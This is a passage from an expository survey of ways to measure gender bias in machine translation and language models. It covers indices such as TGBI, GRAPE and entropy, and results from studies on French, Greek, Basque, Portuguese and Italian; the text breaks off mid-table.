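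Spread shows that the job title affects the gender in the translation, but a tester needs outside information about the jobs to find out whether the pattern follows a stereotype. A system that made every mechanic a woman and every librarian a man would have the same spread as one that did the reverse. Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern in Papago, a Korean translation service, which often made researchers and engineers women and people in cooking jobs men. They suspected that its developers had adjusted it to reduce bias.

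Earlier research on language models also separated the two kinds of bias. In *Stereotype and Skew*, de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021) had models such as BERT fill in a missing pronoun in sentences about two workers. They measured skew by comparing a model's scores for masculine and feminine pronouns, and stereotype by comparing its scores on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes with those on sentences that defied them. They pointed out that a model that always chose "he" would be heavily biased without stereotyping anybody.

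De Vassimon Manela and colleagues also found that models with less skew tended to have more stereotype. One correction, which divided each pronoun's probability by its probability in the same sentence with the jobs hidden, reduced skew but increased stereotype. The table suggests a possible reason. If a model gives each job only one gender, its total departure is fixed at 0.25, so spread must rise when skew falls. This can't be the exact explanation because their formulas were different, but most of their models' choices were close to all-or-nothing. Further training on text that included gender-swapped copies of each sentence reduced both skew and stereotype compared with training on the original text alone.

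### TGBI

Researchers often prefer a single number to a pair, and the best known is the translation gender bias index (TGBI), which Cho and colleagues proposed in 2019. For a set of sentences, let *p*_w, *p*_m and *p*_n be the shares of feminine, masculine and neutral translations. The score for the set is

P = √(*p*_w × *p*_m + *p*_n)

and TGBI is the average of P over several sets. Despite its name, a higher value means *less* bias. A fully neutral output scores 1, and a fully masculine or fully feminine one scores 0.

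Google Translate's result for informal Korean sentences shows the calculation. It used feminine forms in 20.25% of them and no neutral ones, so the masculine share was 79.75%, and P = √(0.2025 × 0.7975) ≈ 0.40. These are the scores for all three systems:

| Sentence set | Sentences | Google Translate | Papago | Kakao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | 2,118 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Formal | 2,118 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
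| Impolite | 2,118 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Polite | 2,118 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Negative descriptions | 800 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Positive descriptions | 496 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Occupations | 2,940 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Average (TGBI) | | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The formal sentences scored low. They use *ku salam* ("the person") where the informal ones use *kyay*, and Google translated none of the 2,118 formal sentences with a feminine form. Cho and colleagues cautiously suggested that formal writing in the training data is more often by and about men.

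The seven sets come from dividing the same 4,236 sentences by formality, again by politeness, and again by content. The choice of division can change the score, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Google's average is 0.23 over the formal and informal sets but 0.30 over the polite and impolite ones, although the translations are identical. Anyone comparing TGBI across studies therefore has to check that the sets match.

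A more serious flaw is that the formula mixes neutrality with balance. A system that leaves 25% of its translations neutral and makes the rest masculine scores √(0 × 0.75 + 0.25) = 0.5. A system with no neutral translations gets the same score if half of its translations are feminine and half are masculine.

For a given neutral share *p*_n, the score lies between √*p*_n, when all the gendered translations have one gender, and (1 + *p*_n)/2, when they split evenly. At high neutral shares this range is tiny, so the score barely depends on the balance of masculine and feminine forms. Singh (2023), in *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted*, reports a score of 0.926 for IndicTrans, an open-source system, on polite Hindi sentences, which is possible only if about 85% of the translations were neutral. Many of these may use "they" for a group of people rather than as a gender-neutral singular, because,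 as *Evaluating Gender Bias in Hindi-English Machine Translation (2021)* points out, the polite Hindi pronoun *ve* is mostly plural in modern text.

IndicTrans had the highest TGBI of the four systems Singh tested, at 0.74. But when the Hindi grammar showed that a friend was a woman, it still translated the friend as a man at least 98% of the time. Singh concluded that TGBI can hide bias and considered it impractical. When the source language forces a speaker to leave gender out, Singh thought it more practical to show both versions or pick one at random with a 50% chance of each. The two results are compatible because the TGBI score concerns ambiguous sentences and the 98% figure concerns sentences that state gender, but they are a good reason not to treat a high TGBI as proof that a system is fair.

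The square root also raises the scores of lopsided systems. Cho and colleagues included it to soften the penalty for gendered translations, which most systems produced. With no neutral translations, a system that translates 99% of people as men scores 0.10, and one that translates 80% as men scores 0.40, four fifths of the 0.50 that an equal split gets. The score stays the same if *p*_w and *p*_m are swapped, so it doesn't show which gender the system favours.

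### GRAPE

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues proposed a measure called GRAPE (Gender Ratio Probabilities), which does show the direction. It compares the observed share *p* of one gender with a reference share *p*_ref:

GRAPE = (*p* − *p*_ref) / *p*_ref

A system with a masculine share of 96% has a masculine GRAPE of (0.96 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.92 when the reference is an equal split, so it produces masculine forms 92% more often than the reference. Its feminine GRAPE is (0.04 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.92. GRAPE works well with this reference, where it equals twice the skew with a plus or minus sign.

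With other references, dividing by *p*_ref causes trouble. In each row below, the system's masculine share is ten points above the reference.

| Reference masculine share | System's masculine share | Masculine GRAPE | Feminine GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| 5% | 15% | 2.00 | −0.11 |
| 1% | 11% | 10.00 | −0.10 |

The same ten-point difference looks modest or enormous depending on the job and on which gender the tester reports. If the reference is 0%, the masculine value is undefined. As with Farkas and Németh's measure B, a few jobs in which one gender is rare can dominate an average. The plain difference *p* − *p*_ref, in percentage points, avoids this and would be ten in every row.

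A single GRAPE value for a whole test set also can't detect stereotyping. A system that translates half the jobs as masculine and half as feminine scores 0 against an equal split, even if the genders match stereotypes, so the measure is more useful when calculated separately for each job.

### Binary entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. For a masculine share *p*, the binary entropy is

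H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The entropy of the split is 1 bit at 50:50, when nobody can do better than guess the gender of the next translation. It falls to 0.47 bits at 90:10 and to 0 when every translation has the same gender. Staliūnaitė and colleagues use a version called Gender Entropy, sorting the 128 sampled translations of each sentence by the gender of one noun.

Entropy is a natural choice for studying a model's uncertainty, but a poor way to spot a small skew, because it barely changes near an equal split. The 58:42 split that began this section has an entropy of 0.98 bits, so close to the 1 bit of an equal split that few readers would notice the masculine skew. Like TGBI, entropy has the same value for 90% masculine as for 90% feminine.

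The result also depends on whether the tester calculates entropy before or after combining the jobs. If five jobs are always translated as masculine and five always as feminine, the combined translations have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as if a coin flip had decided each gender. Averaging the entropies of the individual jobs gives 0. The difference between the two figures measures how much the job title reveals about the gender, so it plays the same role as spread. Staliūnaitė and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating entropy for each sentence separately.

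Small samples make entropy look too low. Ten tosses of a fair coin often split 6:4 or 7:3, so their average entropy is about 0.92 bits instead of the true 1 bit. With 128 samples, the average error is under 0.01 bits.

### Figures to report together

Here are the same four systems, plus a fifth that leaves a quarter of its translations neutral for every job and makes the rest masculine. TGBI treats the ten jobs as one set, and GRAPE is the masculine value measured against an equal split. Every measure except TGBI leaves out neutral translations.

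| System | Skew | Spread | TGBI | GRAPE | Entropy, jobs combined | Entropy, average per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every job 50:50 | 0 points | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Five jobs masculine, five feminine | 0 points | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All masculine | 50 points | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight jobs masculine, two feminine | 30 points | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 25% neutral, the rest masculine | 50 points | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

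TGBI gives three very different systems the same score. Skew, spread and the neutral share together distinguish all five systems, though no single column does.

A tester should report the raw counts of masculine, feminine, neutral and unlabelled translations first, so that readers can calculate any index they like. Next should come the masculine share, with an interval that accounts for jobs appearing in more than one sentence, and then the spread of that share across jobs. Miller recommends stating the number of groups alongside the number of questions, which here are jobs and sentences. The share for each job belongs in an appendix or a chart, because two systems with the same spread can differ on which jobs they translate as feminine.

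For the example of 20 jobs, the report could read: "The system translated 200 sentences, ten for each of 20 jobs. Of the translations, 116 were masculine and 84 feminine, and none were neutral or unlabelled. The masculine share was 58% (95% interval 38% to 76%, allowing for repeated jobs). The spread across jobs was 0.22 out of a possible 0.25." The spread is close to its maximum because the system nearly always gives a job the same gender. The interval includes 50%, so 20 jobs are too few to tell whether the system favours men overall.

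## Telling stereotype from knowledge and from grammatical convention

A masculine share of 90% shows that a system departs from an equal split, but it doesn't show why. The system may have learned facts about the workforce from its training text, such as that most mechanics are men. It may have learned stereotypes, which can differ from the facts. Or it may be following a grammatical convention. Speakers of French, Spanish and many other languages also use the masculine generically, for mixed groups and for people whose gender they don't know. A system that writes *le médecin* for every doctor could be applying that convention without treating doctors as men.

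### What each explanation predicts

All of these explanations can account for a masculine skew, but they predict different patterns across jobs. This table uses invented figures to show the masculine share each one predicts for four jobs.

| Job | Following the workforce | Following stereotypes | Following convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 95% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| Doctor | 50% | 80% | nearly 100% |
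| Journalist | 50% | 50% | nearly 100% |
| Midwife | 5% | 5% | nearly 100% |

Translations of "miner" can't distinguish between the explanations, because all of them predict a masculine form. "Doctor" can separate knowledge of the workforce from stereotype, since in this example half of doctors are women but people still tend to picture a man. "Journalist" and "midwife" show whether the system is following the grammatical convention of defaulting to the masculine. The pattern across occupations matters more than the exact percentages, because a system that always picks the most likely form turns an 80% preference into 100% of its output.

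Jobs like the doctor in this table can be hard to find. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who usually does each of 12 jobs and 10 household tasks. The American answers about jobs, from only 30 people, had a correlation of 0.95 with official labour statistics, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correlation of *r* between two references increases the variance of their estimated effects by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*²), which is about 10 when *r* is 0.95, so a tester needs about ten times as many jobs to separate the effects as with two unrelated references.

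In India the correlation between public perception and official statistics was only 0.42. Most of the disagreement concerned informal work, where official surveys tend to undercount women. For those jobs, perception may be more accurate than the statistics, so a system that follows perception isn't necessarily repeating a false belief.

### Six systems on GAMBIT

Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues presented the GAMBIT results in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. They had six systems translate the dataset's English texts into French and Greek. The systems were Google Translate, Claude 3.5, the small language model EuroLLM-1.7B, and three open translation models (M2M100 and two sizes of NLLB).

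Measured against an equal split, the GRAPE scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.97 towards the masculine. The masculine share here is (1 + GRAPE)/2, so the translations were 79% to 98.5% masculine. The larger NLLB model had the lowest score in both languages, and the highest score was Google Translate's in Greek. The paper also gives scores measured against labour data, and comparing the two sets shows that translations matching the workforce would have been about 51% masculine in French and 57% in Greek. The makeup of the workforce therefore explains very little of the overall skew.

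The results for individual occupations were lopsided too. An average system gave 374 of the 436 occupations the same gender in more than 80% of the texts, and for most of them that gender was masculine. Only about 30 occupations had a masculine share between 30% and 70%. Midwives, nurses and cleaning supervisors were among the few that every system made mostly feminine. The masculine ones included miners and judges, but also visual artists and secondary school teachers, whom people don't particularly associate with either gender.

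To test this pattern, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues sorted jobs into three groups using ratings published in 1975, in which people scored jobs from 1 (most masculine) to 7 (most feminine). Here are each group's masculine shares, converted from the GRAPE scores, with French first and Greek second.

| System | "Men's" jobs | Neutral jobs | "Women's" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-600M | 98%, 97% | 97%, 97% | 54%, 57% |
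| NLLB-1.3B | 90%, 88% | 84%, 86% | 41%, 57% |
| M2M100 | 98%, 99% | 99%, 98% | 71%, 67% |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 98%, 96% | 94%, 89% | 46%, 39% |
| Google Translate | 98%, over 99% | 98%, over 99% | 55%, 73% |
| Claude 3.5 | 98%, 99% | 93%, 98% | 39%, 48% |

The neutral jobs are the most informative. Stereotypes alone would put these jobs near 50% masculine, but the systems use the masculine for them almost as often as for the "men's" jobs. This suggests convention, or some other general preference for the masculine. Convention alone can't explain the results, though, because the systems use the masculine far less often for the "women's" jobs. They seem to use the masculine unless they associate a job strongly with women, and even then they use the feminine only about half the time.

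Most systems made secretaries masculine in French more than 80% of the time, although in 2023 more than 90% of the people in this occupational group in France were women. This counts against the workforce explanation, and equally against stereotyping, because secretary is a stereotypical woman's job. Grammatical convention fits better, but not perfectly, because the systems had no awkward feminine noun to avoid. *Secrétaire* has the same form for men and women, and *la secrétaire* is an everyday phrase.

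### Stereotypes or the workforce

In GAMBIT, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues also compared each system's choices with the 1975 stereotype ratings and with recent employment in France or Greece, using 59 broader groups of jobs. Across the six systems and two languages, the correlation with stereotypes was higher in 11 of 12 cases and tied in the other. It averaged 0.51, compared with 0.44 for employment.

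Like the Hungarian study, this favours stereotypes, but only weakly. With 59 groups, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.67, and the paper doesn't test whether the difference is significant. The 12 cases also aren't independent, because they share the same texts and ratings.

A system could also match the 1975 ratings because its training text includes many older descriptions of who did which job. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues remark that the translations often resemble the workforce of decades ago, when women worked in a narrower range of jobs. Such a match would reflect outdated knowledge, which is hard to tell apart from a stereotype because many stereotypes were once closer to the truth.

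A correlation also does not measure the overall level of masculine forms. Suppose a system's masculine share for every job is halfway between the share of men in that job and 100%. Its correlation with the workforce is 1, yet it uses masculine forms 55% of the time for a job that is 10% men. A tester who looks only at the correlation would conclude that the system follows the workforce and miss its masculine default. Testers also have to compare the average masculine share with the reference.

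The pattern across jobs was similar in French and Greek, with an average correlation of 0.76 between a system's results in the two languages. Grammatical convention alone wouldn't produce this correlation, because it applies equally to all jobs and so creates no differences between them. The systems must have learned associations between jobs and genders that carry over between the two languages.

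### Basque into Spanish and French

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender and uses the same pronouns for men and women. It adapted WinoMT into 1,827 Basque sentences and tested 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Google Translate. These are more recent than most of the systems tested on GAMBIT, though the developers of all three language models have since released newer ones.

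All the systems favoured masculine forms. Their choices also followed the Basque workforce to some extent, but the strength of the relationship varied widely. These are the correlations for some of the systems:

| System | Into Spanish | Into French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| NLLB-200-3.3B | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B (Llama adapted to Basque) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
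| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

A newer or more capable model doesn't necessarily match the gender makeup of the workforce more closely. NLLB, an older model built only for translation, matched it about as closely as GPT-5. Further training on Basque also improved the match, as the gap between Latxa and the original Llama shows. The study didn't measure public perception, so these correlations can't show whether the systems' gender choices reflected the workforce or stereotypes that resemble it.

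The results for jobs done mostly by women are easier to interpret. Housekeepers in the Basque Country are 96.5% women, but their average GRAPE scores imply that the systems translated them as masculine about 85% of the time in Spanish and 90% in French. Receptionists and hairdressers were also mostly translated as masculine. Nurses were the only workers whom several systems consistently translated as mostly feminine. Both the workforce and stereotypes predict feminine housekeepers, so this result favours grammatical convention as the explanation. Murillo and colleagues attribute the skew partly to the masculine being the unmarked form in Spanish and French.

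### Italian, Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch

Many of the ambiguous words in *ConGA*'s test sentences, which aren't mainly about occupations, are "I", "you" or "they". These words have no workforce share or job stereotype. When TowerInstruct-7B used a gendered Italian form for an ambiguous person, it chose the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times. For mBART, an older translation model, the counts were 221 and 29. The masculine shares are 86% and 88%, so a strong masculine default doesn't depend on job titles.

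Some of these masculine forms are correct Italian. In one sentence, some people were "completely convinced" of a man's guilt, and both models used *convinti*, the masculine plural that Italian also uses for mixed groups. ConGA still tags it as masculine, so a tester who wants to know whether a system treats people as men should count plurals separately.

The GENDEROUS results resemble GAMBIT's. Hackenbuchner and colleagues tested DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and EuroLLM 9B. In Greek, German and Spanish, the systems translated both the jobs held mostly by men and the balanced jobs as masculine 87% to 93% of the time, whatever adjective the sentence contained. Most of the remaining translations were errors. Only the jobs held mostly by women varied much. Among these, "assistant", which has the smallest share of women in the United States, was more likely to be masculine than "secretary",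 "receptionist" or "housekeeper". The systems therefore distinguished between jobs only where the association with women was strong enough to counter the masculine default.

In Dutch, by contrast, between 60% and 75% of the translations were neutral, because most Dutch job titles have no separate feminine form in ordinary use. Some feminine forms also have another meaning. For example, *boerin*, the feminine of *boer* ("farmer"), usually suggests a farmer's wife.

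The Dutch results depend heavily on whether the labeller accepts the convention. Hackenbuchner and colleagues counted a noun as neutral if the main Dutch dictionary lists it as suitable for any gender, and by that rule most of the translations were neutral. GPT-4o, asked to label the same translations, labelled most of them male. Its agreement with the human labels averaged only 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

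### Portuguese and a hidden pronoun effect

Xu and Mendes (2026) found a different pattern in *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*. They took 120 sentences from WinoMT and looked at the person in each whose gender the sentence did not state. Half of these people had stereotypically male jobs and half had stereotypically female ones.

| System | Overall masculine share | "Men's" jobs made masculine | "Women's" jobs made masculine |
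|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 62% | 60 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| DeepL | 66% | 59 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 63% | 53 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54% | 46 of 60 | 19 of 60 |

The skew is much smaller than in the French and Greek tests, but the difference between jobs is much larger. Google Translate translated every person in a "men's" job as masculine and three quarters of those in "women's" jobs as feminine. At first sight, this is strong evidence of stereotyping and only weak evidence of convention.

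The sentences allow another explanation, however. In "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery," Xu and Mendes take "she" to be the mechanic, which leaves the clerk's gender open. They deliberately chose sentences in which the pronoun goes against the stereotype of the person it refers to, and in these sentences it matches the stereotype of the other person. A system that mistakenly linked "she" to the clerk would make the clerk feminine even if it had no stereotypes about clerks.

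Such mistakes could explain part of the difference from GAMBIT, whose texts each describe one worker without revealing the worker's gender. A tester could check this by removing the pronoun and translating the sentences again. If the translations still made the clerks feminine, stereotyping would be the better explanation.

*Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT* (Oprea, 2025) compared the two products on 175 constructed sentences in five target languages. Both tended to use the masculine for people whose gender was ambiguous. ChatGPT offered alternatives more often, but its main translations followed a similar pattern to Google's. The size of the tendency varied with the language and the type of sentence, as one would expect if convention played some part, though Oprea draws no conclusions about the cause.

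### A male default without gendered grammar

Convention can't be the whole explanation, because models also favour men in tasks where grammar doesn't force the choice. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) used pictures in which a person's gender was unclear. Four models classified hairdressers as male 88% to 97% of the time, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. For florists, one model wrote in its reasoning that people typically associate such jobs with women but still answered "male", which contradicts both the workforce and the stereotype.

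Kazemi and colleagues found a similar pattern in generated writing. They asked eight language models, including GPT-5.1, who usually does a job or household task, then had the same models write a script or other piece of media about a person doing it. The direct answers averaged 44% male, but 66% of the people in the generated media were men. For cooks, the male share rose from 16% to 79%. The comparison is rough, because converting answers such as "most often men" into percentages requires an assumption. A model can therefore give women a large share of a job when asked about it and still write mostly about men. Likewise, a masculine translation of "cook" doesn't show that the model lacks information about the gender of cooks.

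The differences between languages in this experiment are also evidence against a purely grammatical explanation. The shift towards men was large in Hindi and Yoruba, smaller in Swahili, and absent in Hausa. If the generic masculine had caused the shift, it should have appeared in Hausa, which divides nouns into masculine and feminine, and not in Yoruba or Swahili, which don't.

A likelier source is the text and film that people produce. Kazemi and colleagues cite analyses of film and television in which about 75% of characters are men. In *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026), a study of English-language fiction, neutral words such as "person" leaned masculine in 14.9% of cases and feminine in 7.5% in one collection of novels. The figures for a science fiction collection were 11.4% and 5.1%. Writers, too, tend to treat a man as the typical person, and a model trained on their work can learn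 to do the same.

This habit and the generic masculine both produce *le médecin* in a French translation. Telling them apart requires examining what the masculine form means in the target language.

### The case for convention

Defenders of using the masculine can point out that grammatical gender isn't a statement about a person's body or identity. As *FairTranslate* explains for French, one of its main functions is to link the words in a sentence through agreement, whether the noun refers to a person or a table. The French word *personne* is feminine even when the person is a man, and nobody takes it to mean that he is a woman. On this view, a masculine job title needn't mean that the worker is a man.

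Some feminine forms are also poor alternatives, such as the rude Russian *vrachikha* and the ambiguous Dutch *boerin*. A system that avoids such words follows usage, so counting each avoided feminine as evidence of bias would penalize good translation.

These points are sound, but they apply only to some words, since most of the languages in these tests have ordinary feminine forms for most jobs. Conventions also change. The Greek *vouleftis* ("member of parliament") traditionally served for both men and women, but Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues report that the feminine *vouleftria* is becoming more common in the media and public debate. A system trained mostly on older text could keep applying a convention that speakers are giving up.

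The generic masculine is also most natural for groups and for people in general, as in "a doctor must be patient". But many test sentences, such as "The assistant finished the work", are about one particular person whose gender the reader doesn't know. Spanish speakers who knew the assistant was a woman would say *la asistente*, so a reader who sees *el asistente* has some reason to think of a man.

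People also default to the masculine, which helps explain a system's behaviour but doesn't make it unbiased. A useful comparison is with professional translators working on the same sentences. If the translators chose the masculine 85% of the time and the system chose it 95% of the time, the system would be adding ten percentage points to the translators' own skew. The other 35 points would still be a departure from an equal split, but the software wouldn't be their only source.

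### How readers understand generic masculines

The strongest reply to the argument from convention comes from experiments on readers. Pascal Gygax, Ute Gabriel and colleagues published one of the best known in 2008, in *Generically Intended, but Specifically Interpreted*. Participants read a sentence about a group of people, such as social workers walking through a station, and then a second sentence that mentioned some women or some men in the group. They decided whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation of the first.

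In English, where the job titles have no grammatical gender, the answers followed stereotypes. Participants more readily accepted women among beauticians and men among mechanics. In French and German, the titles were masculine plurals, which grammar books describe as suitable for mixed groups. The masculine form largely overrode the stereotype, and participants accepted men more readily than women even for jobs that people associate with women.

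In a German experiment reported in *Name Your Favorite Musician* (2001), Dagmar Stahlberg, Sabine Sczesny and Friederike Braun asked people to name favourite musicians and other well-known figures. People named fewer women when the question used the generic masculine than when it mentioned both genders.

These experiments show that a masculine form can lead readers to think of men even when the writer meant it generically. A system may therefore choose the masculine because of convention and still cause harm. A French reader who sees *le secrétaire* in 80% of translations about secretaries will probably picture more men than someone reading the English originals.

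The experiments are about how a masculine form affects readers, whereas GAMBIT is about the pattern of a system's choices, so the experiments don't show that the system was following a stereotype. A system could apply a grammatical convention without stereotyping secretaries and still produce translations that make women less visible.

The evidence also has limits. Gygax and colleagues tested plurals, but many translation tests use singular nouns. People's reactions may have changed as paired and neutral forms have become more common. The experiments showed a tendency, which doesn't justify treating every masculine noun as equivalent to the word "man".

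### Pronouns and inflected nouns

A masculine pronoun in English is easier to interpret than a masculine noun in French. English writers once used "he" generically, but when "he is a doctor" refers to a particular person, nearly every reader understands that the doctor is a man. Grammatical convention is therefore a weak justification for translating the Hungarian "ő egy orvos" as "he is a doctor", and "she" and "they" are ordinary alternatives.

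For nouns, a tester can ask whether speakers would use the same form for a woman they know. They would for most Dutch job titles and for the Russian *vrach* ("doctor"), so those nouns alone are weak evidence of gender. They would not use *el asistente* ("the assistant") for a woman, because the article would change to *la*. A feminine verb can still show that the *vrach* is a woman, but without such a clue the translation should be counted as neutral.

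Labelling gender by the noun or by the verb can change a result considerably. Suppose a system translates 100 sentences about doctors into Russian and uses *vrach* in all of them, with a masculine verb in 40, a feminine verb in 10 and no gendered verb in 50. Labelling by the noun gives a masculine share of 100%. Labelling by the verb makes 50 translations neutral and gives a masculine share of 80% among the rest, which is a smaller skew based on half as many translations. Even the 80% should be read with some caution, since Russian speakers can also use masculine agreement generically.

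Testing one model on two language pairs can help separate convention from a habit of treating people as men. A tester could translate sentences about the same jobs from Hungarian into English and from English into French. If the model used "he" about half the time in English but made 95% of the French nouns masculine, convention would be a good explanation for most of the French skew. If it used "he" 90% of the time, the French result would probably have the same cause as the English one. The comparison is more informative than either result alone, but it isn't exact, because a model may have learned more from one language pair than from the other.

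Among the translations with "he" or "she" that Prates and colleagues collected from Google Translate in 2018, about 83% had "he". Google Translate's masculine share on GAMBIT was higher, at 96% in French and 98.5% in Greek. The difference may reflect a grammatical convention of defaulting to the masculine, but it could also come from the different jobs and sentences tested or from seven years of changes to Google Translate.

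### From pattern to explanation

The table is for a tester who has several texts for each job, has checked that they don't reveal the worker's gender, and knows the makeup of the workforce and how the public sees the jobs.

| Pattern in the translations | Explanation it favours | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine nouns for nearly every job, including jobs done mostly by women | Convention, or a habit of treating people as men | Translate the same jobs into English from a language with neutral pronouns |
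| "He" for nearly every job in English | A habit of treating people as men | Ask a general-purpose model directly who does these jobs, to see whether it lacks the information |
| Masculine for "men's" and neutral jobs, mixed or feminine for "women's" jobs | A masculine default combined with associations between jobs and genders | Look at jobs whose workforce and reputation differ |
| Neutral jobs near 50%, and choices closer to the workforce where it differs from perception | Knowledge of the workforce | Repeat the comparison with data from another country or period |
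| Neutral jobs near 50%, and choices closer to perception where it differs from the workforce | Stereotyping | Compare the choices with older labour data, in case the knowledge is outdated |
| The gender matches a pronoun that refers to somebody else | Confusion about the pronoun | Remove the pronoun and translate again |
| Masculine nouns that speakers also use for women they know | Ordinary usage, with little evidence about gender | Label by articles, verbs and adjectives, and count unmarked cases as neutral |

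## Whether a skew under ambiguity predicts errors when gender is stated

When the source doesn't state gender, a masculine default doesn't make any single translation wrong. It would be more worrying if the default also meant that a system translates women as men when the source calls them "she". Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a skew predicts which gender a system's errors will favour, but not how many errors it will make.

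### One sentence with three pronouns

To illustrate the two main measures, suppose a system translates the *he*, *she* and *they* versions of WinoMT's mechanic sentence into Italian.

Minimal Pair Accuracy, which Manna and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the "he" and "she" versions. It is the share of pairs in which the system gets both genders right, for example by writing *il meccanico* for "he" and *la meccanica* for "she". Prior Bias, which they added in March 2026, uses the "they" version to measure the shares of masculine and feminine forms when there is no gender cue.

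Pair accuracy is stricter than ordinary accuracy because a system gets no credit for always giving a job the same gender. A translator that always uses masculine forms, or always follows the stereotype of the job, gets half of the individual sentences right but none of the pairs. One that picks genders at random gets both sentences right in ½ × ½ = 25% of pairs. A system that scores well below 25% is therefore giving most jobs the same gender whatever the pronoun, rather than guessing at random.

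In principle, the two measures are independent. A translator that follows every pronoun and otherwise uses the masculine would have a pair accuracy and a masculine share of 100%. Only tests of real systems can show whether a strong default and poor use of pronouns usually go together.

### Llama 2 and two models built on it

The March 2026 study by Manna and colleagues compared three models of the same size on English-to-Italian translation. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on multilingual text and translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further to follow translation instructions.

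| Model | "He" sentences right | "She" sentences right | Pairs right | Masculine share with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

Here the two faults seem to go together, since TowerInstruct has both the weakest masculine default and the best pair accuracy. It lost about eight points on men and gained nearly 29 on women. A system that replaced some masculine defaults with feminine ones would also gain on women and lose on men, but it would get no more pairs right. TowerInstruct got almost three times as many pairs right as Llama 2, so it made better use of the pronouns. It still did slightly worse than mBART, an older and smaller model that scored 38.5% in the 2025 tests.

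The study also reports separate accuracies for men and women on the paired sentences. Llama 2 was right on about 80% of the "he" sentences and got both sentences right in 13% of pairs, so in about 67% of pairs it was right only on the "he" sentence.

| Model | Both right | Only "he" right | Only "she" right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13% | 67% | 12% | 8% |
| TowerBase | 12% | 64% | 13% | 11% |
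| TowerInstruct | 37% | 36% | 16% | 11% |

When a model is right only on "he", it has usually written the masculine both times. Of Llama 2's pairs with exactly one right answer, 85% were right on "he", which matches its masculine share with "they". The figures are 83% and 86% for TowerBase, and 68% and 75% for TowerInstruct. The match is rough because translations without a gender label count as wrong here. But it suggests that when these models fail to follow a pronoun, they produce masculine and feminine forms in about the same proportions as they would without it.

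A simple model of the errors shows what this implies. Suppose a system follows the pronoun with probability *c*, and otherwise falls back on its default, which is masculine with probability *p*. Then

error rate for women = (1 − *c*) × *p*

error rate for men = (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)

On a test with equal numbers of men and women, the average error rate is (1 − *c*)/2, which doesn't depend on *p*. Instead, *p* determines how the errors divide between men and women. With *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.2, the system gets 72% of women and 8% of men wrong. If *c* rises to 0.9 and *p* stays the same, these rates fall to 9% and 1%.

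In practice, *c* also depends on the job. About three quarters of Llama 2's correct pairs involved jobs that people associate with women. Assuming the test has equal numbers of "men's" and "women's" jobs, Llama 2 got about 19% of pairs right for "women's" jobs and 7% for "men's" jobs. Neither Llama 2 nor TowerBase produced *la meccanica*. TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost evenly between the two kinds of job.

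### TowerPlus

In November 2026, Manna and colleagues repeated the test in four languages and added Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, and two translation models built on it, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus. Each cell below gives the share of pairs translated correctly, followed by the share of masculine translations with "they".

| Model | Italian | Spanish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
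| Llama 2 | 12.9%, 85.8% | 16.4%, 85.6% | 15.5%, 81.4% | 20.4%, 87.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3%, 76.3% | 43.6%, 77.7% | 37.9%, 73.3% | 46.5%, 77.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 10.2%, 85.7% | 20.4%, 87.4% | 10.4%, 83.7% | 23.9%, 86.1% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2%, 78.1% | 72.2%, 73.4% | 55.8%, 73.0% | 68.1%, 69.1% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3%, 89.1% | 87.0%, 92.8% | 70.5%, 90.6% | 79.9%, 89.4% |

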